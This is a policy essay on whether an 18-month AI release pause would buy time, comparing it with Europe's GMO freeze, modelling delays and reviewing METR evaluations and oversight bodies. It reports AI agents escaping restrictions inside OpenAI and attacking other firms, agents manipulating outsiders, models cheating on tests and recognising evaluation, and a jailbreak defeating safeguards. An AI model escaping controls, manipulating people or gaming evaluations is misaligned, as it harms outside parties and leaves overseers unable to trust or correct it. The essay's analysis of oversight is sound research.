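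Conner calls the system voluntary "in name only" because of the combined effect of the government's actions, though he accepts that none of them alone creates a licensing system. The government now sets the standard that a model has to meet, helps decide who gets it early, and has a say in when the public does. Companies can refuse to take part, but they have seen what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI limited its launch when asked and then waited for approval.

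People on the right have reached the same conclusion. When Trump signed the order, one commentator predicted that it would become an involuntary approval system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the same commentator wrote that events had proved the prediction correct.

The facts mostly fit this account. OpenAI did not want the limited launch but accepted it, and the order against Anthropic very likely influenced that decision. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI presented its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, but a company hoping for quick approval would be unlikely to say otherwise. However, the government's longest hold lasted 19 days. Nobody knows whether officials could keep a model off the market for a year against its developer's wishes, as a real licensing authority could. A company facing a ban of that length would have much more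 reason to fight it in court.

Conner accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, and thinks even the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He worries that a president could use secret approvals to favour a friendly company, or to give one political party a new model before an election. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which made people suspicious. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the order was meant to hurt a company the administration disliked. There is little evidence for that motive, and the same administration lifted the controls in under three weeks and asked Anthropic's main rival to hold back too. But the motive is hard to rule out while the reasons for the order are secret.

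The US government has fought to keep its framework for AI model release secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

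Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework and anything identifying its legal authority. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Some secrecy about how to test for hacking skills is reasonable, but it is much harder to see why the programme's legal authority should be secret.

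### Halts that no law imposed

No law openly imposed either the American restrictions or the GMO freeze. Europe's governments signed declarations in June 1999 and then withheld their votes. American officials sent a confidential letter to one company and made a request to another.

The effects on predictability were nearly opposite. A seed company in 1999 could read in the approval directive what to submit and how long each authority had to answer, but it had no idea when governments would start following the directive again. An AI company in 2026 has had its answers within weeks but cannot look up the rules. Tech Policy Press proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could say what makes a model covered, which they can't at present. The publication accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but calls for the government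 to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA's director decides.

Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government for weeks before the launch but still lost the model three days after it. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases. It wants Congress to let the government block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, and its October draft bill would do so.

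Companies had weaker rights of appeal in the United States than in Europe, although the European rights were of little use either. Pioneer won its lawsuit over maize 1507 but never got the approval. The American executive order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. OpenAI had no decision to appeal, since it had formally agreed to the limits.

On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable letter. It argued, among other things, that a model's answers are information that the government may not restrict. A week later the government withdrew the controls, which left a court with little to decide. The withdrawal was good for Anthropic's customers, but it probably also means that the government could send another company the same kind of letter.

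## How much time would a release pause buy if research went on?

A release pause would do little to delay dangers that come from AI research itself, because the research would continue. If companies did research at 80% of their normal speed, an 18-month pause would delay dangerous capabilities by about three and a half months. If their research fell as steeply as Europe's GMO field trials did, the delay would be nearly 14 months. The evidence from 2026 suggests a delay of three and a half months or less.

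### A simple formula

Let P be the length of the pause in months. Let s be the speed of research during the pause, as a fraction of the speed it would have had without one. By the end, companies have done s × P months' worth of normal research, so they are P − (s × P) months behind. If research then goes back to normal speed, they stay that far behind, and every capability they have not yet reached arrives that much later:

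delay = P × (1 − s)

If research continues at 80% of its normal pace during an 18-month pause (s = 0.8), the delay is 18 × 0.2, or 3.6 months. If the pace falls by 76%, as GMO field trial notifications did (s = 0.24), the delay is 18 × 0.76, or 13.7 months. If the pause does not slow research at all (s = 1), there is no delay.

The formula works only for capabilities that companies would not reach before the pause ended. Suppose a dangerous capability was three months away when the pause began. At 80% speed, a company would reach it in under four months, and the remaining 14 months of the pause would not delay it further. The model would still be kept from customers until the pause ended. The delay to any harm therefore depends on how far off the capability was and on whether the harm requires customers to have access to the model.

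| Time until the danger arrives without a pause | Danger inside the company, s = 0.8 | Danger from customers, s = 0.8 | Danger inside the company, s = 0.24 | Danger from customers, s = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 months' delay | 15 | 9.5 | 15 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 24 months | 3.6 | 3.6 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

These figures assume that companies release each model as soon as it is ready or as soon as the pause ends. A release pause helps most against the misuse of models that are nearly finished and least against near-term dangers that arise inside the company.

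Many forecasters now think those dangers are close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028. An 18-month release pause starting in January 2027 would last until the middle of 2028, so on these forecasts a company would build such systems before the pause ended.

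Some forecasts are slower. *AI Takeoff*, a forum post by ronbodkin (2026), models research as needing a kind of judgement that AI acquires slowly, and forecasts that AI will start to outperform top experts at nearly everything in February 2029. The simple formula would hold under that forecast, because the pause would end before then.

### Why field trials are a rough guide

The figure of 0.24 is probably too low even for GM crops, because the freeze caused only part of the fall in field trials and large companies could run theirs in the United States. Companies that cut back also drop their least promising projects first, so losing three quarters of the trials may have reduced progress by a smaller fraction.

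During Europe's approval freeze, a company had little reason to pay for field trials of a crop it could not expect to sell. AI development has no equivalent stage that a company could drop without much loss. The model trained for next year's product will also help build its successor, so a company barred from selling that model would still have a good reason to train it.

A halt to AI releases would probably slow AI research, as Europe's approval freeze slowed GMO research, but it is unclear by how much.

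### Money and user feedback

Sales of AI models pay for a lot of the computing power behind research, and they have grown fast. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

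A release pause would mostly stop AI companies' revenue from growing, but it would not end it, because customers could keep paying for the models they already had. The lost growth would matter to companies that have planned their spending around it, and it would matter more in the second year of a pause than in the first, because companies would keep using chips they had already paid for.

If a release pause slowed sales, investors could cut funding for AI. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress comes only from cheaper chips and rising investment, and that investment depends on momentum. A pause that stopped this momentum would, on this view, probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period in which funding is scarce. If that were right, s would be low and might stay low after the pause ended, so the formula would understate the delay.

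The argument is more plausible for a halt to development than for a release pause, because investors under a release pause would still be paying for models that could go on sale on a known date. The post also gives no estimate of how far investment would fall. Still, Anthropic is more exposed to nervous investors now that it is on the stock market. It had been listed for less than two weeks when it announced its training delay on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

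Companies would also lose the feedback they get from customers using new models. ronbodkin quotes the writer Tom Reed, who argues that in most fields outside coding, the data needed for superintelligence will exist only once companies have deployed AI throughout the economy. A laboratory can check in-house whether a program runs or a training method lowers the error rate, but it has a much harder time checking whether a model gives good advice to a hospital manager.

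ronbodkin's model shows how much this could matter. It separates research judgement into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold up at a larger scale, and AI learns this quickly because the feedback is fast and clear. The other is knowing whether a good score reflects real usefulness, and in the model AI learns that six times more slowly. If the second skill improves as fast as the first, the forecast for AI that beats top experts moves from February 2029 to June 2027. The speeds are the author's assumptions, and the post describes a model built with the help of Claude Fable 5.2, so the dates deserve little weight. But the distinction is useful, because it means that s would differ from skill to skill. A release pause would slow progress on skills that need the outside world to test them. It would hardly slow progress on writing code and running AI experiments,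 which are the skills behind recursive self-improvement.

### AI that does the research

The best evidence on how much research depends on internal use comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

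METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different ways of doing the analysis gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

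The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the gap could exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but said it was very unsure. There are other causes, since a better kind of model can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

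The public cannot check most of METR's case. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could say that it had seen the evidence and report its conclusions, but it could not show how the evidence supported them.

Other measures of AI's contribution vary a lot:

- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
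- Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this much extra code implies that researchers more than doubled their output, if the code is as good as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree.
- *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up for research engineers at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later at OpenAI and Anthropic.

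These figures measure how much more people get done, not how much faster the models improve. Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical pace. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

None of this by itself raises s above 1, because s measures research during the pause relative to research that would have happened anyway, and AI would have helped in both cases. But a release pause would leave one of the main sources of progress in place, because companies can use AI in-house without having customers for it.

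METR's estimate also makes the GMO figure look unlikely for AI. If Anthropic now works at 1.9 times the pace it kept between March 2024 and October 2025, then a release pause that cut it to 0.24 of its present speed would leave it at 0.46 of that earlier pace. Its revenue then was a small fraction of today's, and its models were much worse at research. Each step of progress may now cost far more money, as wolajacy's argument suggests, but such a large slowdown would still need something close to an investment collapse.

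Computing power would push s the other way, because a company that cannot launch a new model does not need chips to run it for customers and can use them for experiments. The gain would be modest, because the company would still need chips to run its old models for customers and would have less money to buy new ones. The AI Futures Project's plan would prevent this shift to experiments by making companies reserve chips for outside customers.

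### What limits on internal use would buy

Nobody seems to have published an estimate for a pure release pause. The closest estimates cover the 60- to 90-day waiting period on internal use that Amodei recommends and the two smaller steps that Anthropic has taken.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model for all three. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the waiting periods through the group's latest model of AI takeoff, the phase when AI research speeds itself up.

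| Limit | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
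| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

A 60-day wait can delay progress by more than 60 days because it applies to every new model. Each generation is developed with help from a slightly older AI than it otherwise would be, so it takes a little longer to finish, and the next one starts later. But the total delay is much less than 60 days per generation, because research continues during each wait with the best model that has already completed its own, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind.

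In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) made a cruder estimate. He assumed that six generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, and that no progress happens during each wait. With a 14-day wait per generation, the total delay is 84 days, which he considered pitiful even though he meant the estimate to be generous to Anthropic. Gould and Bostock got 37 days for the same 14-day wait, less than half as much, which is roughly what one would expect if research continues during the wait.

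These estimates probably overstate the delay a real rule would cause. Lifland assumes that the 60 to 90 day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and calls the assumption generous. The 14-day figures assume that a company keeps to the wait throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has promised the wait only as an experiment and only for models that advance the frontier. A company could avoid the wait by improving a model in steps too small to count and using each one immediately.

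annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to close that gap. During training, a company saves successive versions of a model, called checkpoints. Before using one in-house for anything except safety testing, it would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the weights and then wait a set number of days, perhaps ten at first and up to 90 later. A whole family of models would fall under the rule as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. That leaves someone to decide what "substantially" means, but it is much harder to dodge than a rule that applies only to finished models.

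Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their fairly close agreement is weak confirmation. The group's forecasts had also just been badly wrong. Less than three months before METR's assessment, even its most aggressive forecast put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026 at under 4%. Lifland's delays are medians of very wide ranges. But the group wants a full pause on AI research, so it has no reason to exaggerate what a modest wait can do. The rough size of the delays, weeks or a few months, seems more trustworthy than any single number.

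### Why a release pause could do less than a wait

A waiting period works by temporarily keeping researchers from using the newest model. Under a release pause, a company would still use each finished model immediately to help develop the next one, so the mechanism behind the 126 days would be missing.

Anthropic, for comparison, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is prepared to wait longer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and weight security than the company had at the time. No incident prompted the decision.

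Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, it delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right, because the next product may well reach customers six weeks late, which hurts the company commercially, while its researchers spend those weeks improving methods and refining existing models, and later recover most of the lost progress.

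Losing two or three days out of 42 means that s in the formula was about 0.94. If an 18-month pause slowed research only that much, it would buy about a month. It might buy less, because a release pause would not stop any training run. It might also buy more, because it would reduce revenue and user feedback for a year and a half, which a short training delay does not.

Some readers doubted that the training delay slowed anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would now spend the computing power on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is a real sacrifice. Outsiders cannot settle this because they cannot see Anthropic's training schedule, and a release pause would make this kind of problem worse.

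A value of s between 0.8 and 1 looks most likely for AI research itself, at least in the first year. An 18-month release pause would then delay the automation of that research by between zero and 3.6 months. The delay might be longer for capabilities that need practice in the outside world, such as running a business or advising patients. If investors panicked, s would be lower and the delay longer, but anyone who expects this has to explain why investors would panic over products that were only waiting for a release date.

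### The gap between internal and public models

The public already sees less than the companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at released Claude models could argue that Mythos was a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing as before. Adding the unreleased models to the graph defeats that argument and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. That number is an offhand guess, but even a much smaller difference would let a company do things with a model that its customers never see.

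A release pause would widen this gap every month. When it ended, the public would receive everything the companies had learned during it, which is s × P months of normal progress. Added to the delay, that always comes to P:

- With s at 0.8, an 18-month pause gives a delay of 3.6 months and a jump of 14.4 months' progress.
- With s at 0.24, it gives a delay of 13.7 months and a jump of 4.3 months' progress.

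A pause that gains little time also causes the biggest shock when it ends, and lengthening the pause would not reduce one problem at the expense of the other. The jump would be larger than 14.4 months suggests. The newer pace is 1.9 times Anthropic's pace between 2024 and 2025, so the same progress would have taken more than two years at the older pace.

A big jump in capability is bad for the same reason that releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have been: attackers get a much stronger tool on the same day as the people who have to fix the security flaws. Schools, courts and employers would have had 18 months to adapt to the old models, but would then have little time to adapt to the new ones. The pause would help them only if they used it to prepare for models they weren't allowed to try.

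The pause could end gradually. Companies could release their held-back models a few months apart, weakest first, and give each one to vetted defenders before the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Each release would then be about as big a step as an ordinary new model, and everyone would get some warning of the next.

A staged ending would work, but slowly. If companies research at normal speed after the pause and public models improve at twice that speed, the gap shrinks by one month each month, so a 14.4-month gap takes 14.4 months to clear. If public models improve at only one and a half times normal speed, it takes nearly 29 months. Meanwhile, companies would still be holding back models they could sell, so a staged ending amounts to a second, looser release pause that may last longer than the first. Regulators would have to enforce it against companies that had already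 waited a year and a half, and each company would have an incentive to skip straight to its best model.

Staged release also does nothing to narrow the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases. The company would still be using its strongest model to develop the next one while the public tried out a model from the year before.

### Dangers that do not wait for customers

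In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using internally escaped their restrictions and attacked other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, and the attacks on other companies began in July. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

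Yudkowsky and his co-authors campaign against building superintelligence and tell the story with that purpose, but other sources support the basic facts. METR investigated the agents' behaviour independently, and Ball's critical commentary, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), gives the same outline. This swarm helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace.

A release pause would have changed almost nothing about this incident, because the agents were working inside the company and the people they harmed were not customers. It might have made the incident worse, since a company with spare computing power and nothing to sell would have had more capacity to run large groups of agents in-house.

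A waiting period might have helped, but only if the testing was good enough to catch the problem. annawang notes that short tests can easily miss some failures, particularly those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or agents with memories, and suggests lengthening the wait as models improve. Testing also has risks. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention a similar incident in which Anthropic's agents manipulated people outside the company. Close monitoring of agents during testing and internal use is probably the best protection against such cases, but a release pause does not require it.

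Theft is the other danger that comes before release. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the weights themselves. Anthropic gave the security of its weights as one of the main reasons for delaying its next training run. That delay is sensible because a model can't be stolen before it is trained. A release pause would instead let companies build up 18 months of unreleased models, each more valuable to a thief than the last, and it would not cover stolen copies.

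METR's other November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that companies can be slow to recognise how far their internal models have come. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR relied on private data that Anthropic had agreed to share, and a release pause would not oblige any other company to do the same.

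## Could oversight bodies be built in that time?

A government could set up a capable AI testing institute during an 18-month release pause, but it would struggle to give the institute legal powers in that time. The British and American institutes published a joint test of an unreleased model within about a year and a half of being announced, but neither can make a company hand over a model. The EU's AI Office has enforcement powers, but they took effect more than five years after the Commission proposed the law that contains them.

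### What oversight would need

To decide which models may go on sale, a regulator would need agreed tests, staff who can run them, a legal right to examine models before release, and the power to refuse approval. Companies would need a way to appeal. Europe had all of this for GM crops when the freeze began, though governments often ignored the results. Only parts of it existed for AI in December 2026.

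| | EU | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | AI Office | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Legal right to examine a model | Yes, if the model is on the EU market | No | No |
| Power over release | Can order a model off the market but can't refuse it beforehand | None | None, though the Commerce Department used export controls against two models |
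| Appeal | EU courts | Nothing to appeal | None under the voluntary framework |

The EU has the strongest oversight system, but the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A company could probably use a model in-house for a year before the AI Office had a clear right to examine it.

There are almost no agreed tests for the dangers of frontier AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines in detail a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, which covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement. There is no accepted way to measure the last two, and even the first two lack agreed test methods. The proposal also never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Such definitions can take years. Congress passed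 a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and by Khan's account there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

Staffing looks easier. The think tank IFP recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year, far less than frontier AI companies spend. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private auditing industry. METR has six people inside Anthropic. Teams of that size at all five developers would total 30 inspectors. That is probably too few, but it suggests that headcount is not the main obstacle. Expertise is scarcer, because the people who know the most about testing frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them.

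### How long existing bodies took

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. Its proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. Governments and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The final law appeared in July 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

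Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start on the same day. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Parliament adopted the AI part in June 2026, and the Council gave final approval that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new regulation delayed most high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Others will apply from August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

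The omnibus did not change the timetable for frontier AI. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) confirms that the AI Office got its enforcement powers on the planned date, and the rule that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI also took effect on time. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus bought Brussels time without fixing this. The omnibus did nearly the opposite of the GMO freeze by delaying the rules while the products stayed on sale, which gave regulators 16 more months without protecting anyone.

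Britain and the United States were much faster because they did not wait for a law. The British government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when the United States also announced an institute. A year later, the two institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of an Anthropic model. The next table compares these times with those of the GMO laws, counted from the Commission's proposal for each law.

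| Law or body | Time until it was working | Can it make a company comply? |
|---|---|---|
| US institute, to first joint test | 1 year | No |
| UK institute, to first joint test | 1 year 7 months | No |
| European Food Safety Authority | 2 years 6 months | No, it advises |
| GMO labelling and tracing rules | 2 years 9 months | Yes |
| GMO directive of 2001 | 4 years 8 months | Yes |
| AI Act, enforcement against general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months | Yes |
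| AI Act, most high-risk duties | 6 years 7 months | Yes |
| AI Act, last high-risk duties | 7 years 3 months | Yes |

The AI Act took five years and three months to get from proposal to enforcement, four months less than the GMO freeze lasted. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, since the 2021 proposal was not about frontier AI. Parliament voted for its own rules on the models behind chatbots in June 2023, and enforcement began just over three years later. That is still twice as long as an 18-month pause.

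The bodies that started quickly can't compel anyone, and governments can also change them quickly. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and the Trump administration turned the American one into CAISI, both without a new law.

The omnibus also shows that the EU can change a law in about seven months when enough governments want to, although postponing duties is easier than creating them. Most governments would need a new law to impose a release pause, and they could put inspection powers in the same law. With GMOs, European governments instead stopped approvals long before the Commission proposed the labelling rules they wanted.

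### Testing by invitation

The UK institute's expertise counts for little without a right of access to models, as it learned in September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 to test before release, the first time the company had left it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 1 September, cites some outside testing by METR, but Anthropic had chosen the tester.

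Later that month, the two leading developers launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day. The White House had reportedly asked them not to share the new models with the British until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports a senior US official's explanation that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it may also explain the Mythos 5.1 decision, but nobody has confirmed that. A foreign institute seems to need the consent of both the company and the company's government for access to new models.

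Even invited testers often get poor access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers sharing one connection to a model with other testers and hitting its usage limits before they could finish thorough tests. In May, Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned that without deeper access, governments might soon be unable to verify companies' claims about loss of control.

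Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company much as bank supervisors work inside large banks, are meant to solve this. METR did a lighter version in February and March 2026, when it reviewed internal models at four companies and could also read the models' raw written reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the full version in October, with METR as the first team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture.

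Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and the same kind of access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in agreed sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into them.

This mattered within weeks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reported no redactions that were important to its conclusions in the spring exercise, apart from exceptions that it flagged. Anthropic then heavily redacted METR's November estimate of the company's research speed. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence was withheld, but not what it contained. Keeping secrets from competitors is a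 fair reason for redaction in a race, but it means the public will see the least evidence about the danger that a release pause would leave untouched.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. The complaint about independence looks weaker than it did in September. METR has since reported, while its staff were still inside the company, that Anthropic's July models may have crossed a warning threshold, though Anthropic thought they hadn't. A captured evaluator would probably have kept that to itself. The complaint about authority stands, since METR can write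 a critical report but can't stop anything.

Other companies have promised to follow. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Then on 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

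1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training as well as after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The first layer has one advantage over a release pause, which is that it applies during training. But the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and it mentions that laws might follow one day. The outside auditor checks controls that the company designed, so a company with weak controls could pass. Khan makes the same objection to OpenAI's framework, whose auditors would test whether a developer had followed its own safety plan. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David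 Sacks treated the problem as more or less dealt with.

Several proposals would give outside evaluators a right to access instead of an invitation. Leicht, in *Send them in*, wants the US government to empower these evaluators and guarantee their access. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a forum proposal based on financial regulation, sensibly suggests that they should see whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on, in proportion to how much the safety case depends on it. Anthropic plans to publish, by 15 December 2026, its own ideas on government support for embedded evaluators, including who should pay them.

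### A crop holds still while people assess it

The Dutch assessors' 15 months of work on Bt11 sweetcorn was still relevant when the Commission approved the sweetcorn in 2004, because the plant had not changed.

Anthropic announced new models in April and June 2026 and twice in September, or about one every eight weeks. At that rate it would announce eight in the 15 months the Dutch took to assess one genetically modified sweetcorn. A regulator that took as long over each model would finish its report long after the company's own researchers had stopped using that model.

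A release pause would partly solve this, because the company can lock a finished model's weights and testers can take as long as they need. That would suit the vetting of individual models fairly well, but even a locked model differs from a maize plant in two ways.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that AI models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them, which leaves testers guessing how they would behave otherwise. Field trials of GM maize do not have this problem, since the plant does not produce less toxin because it is being tested.

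The software around the model also changes. An AI agent is a model plus a "harness", the program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has said that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An assessor's correct test result from January could therefore be out of date by June if someone wrote a better harness for the same model. A new jailbreak can likewise make a test of a model's safeguards out of date, as Anthropic found three days after it released Fable 5.

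Tests of dangerous abilities also become outdated. They are useful only while some models pass and others fail, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 80 days to match Mythos Preview on a leading test of hacking skill. By contrast, the EU's method for assessing an insect-resistant maize in 2001 still worked in 2009, when EFSA used much the same approach to support renewing MON810.

Accurate conclusions can also mislead. In its September document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's effect on the speed of the company's research was "in line with current trends", and METR's testing then supported that judgment. Two months later METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the trend had become steeper. But a regulator who had read only the first would have had a badly outdated picture of the company.

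These are reasons to inspect the developer continuously, not just each model once. Permanent inspectors don't have to start again with each release, and they can notice when a test stops being informative. Europe's GMO system didn't need continuous inspection, and a close copy of it would produce thorough reports on models that were already obsolete.

### Is time worth more than it was in 2023?

Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023, but he argues for it now because he considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong.

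He is probably right about the research. Nobody in 2023 could have studied how a swarm of agents attacks a grader, because no agents could do it. The institutions are better now too. A pause starting tomorrow would at least begin with people who know how to test a model, whereas a six-month pause starting with the open letter of March 2023 would have ended in September, before either the British or the American institute existed.

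But Amodei is mainly talking about alignment research by developers. The gold mine he describes is inside their companies, so it doesn't help a regulator who has no access to them.

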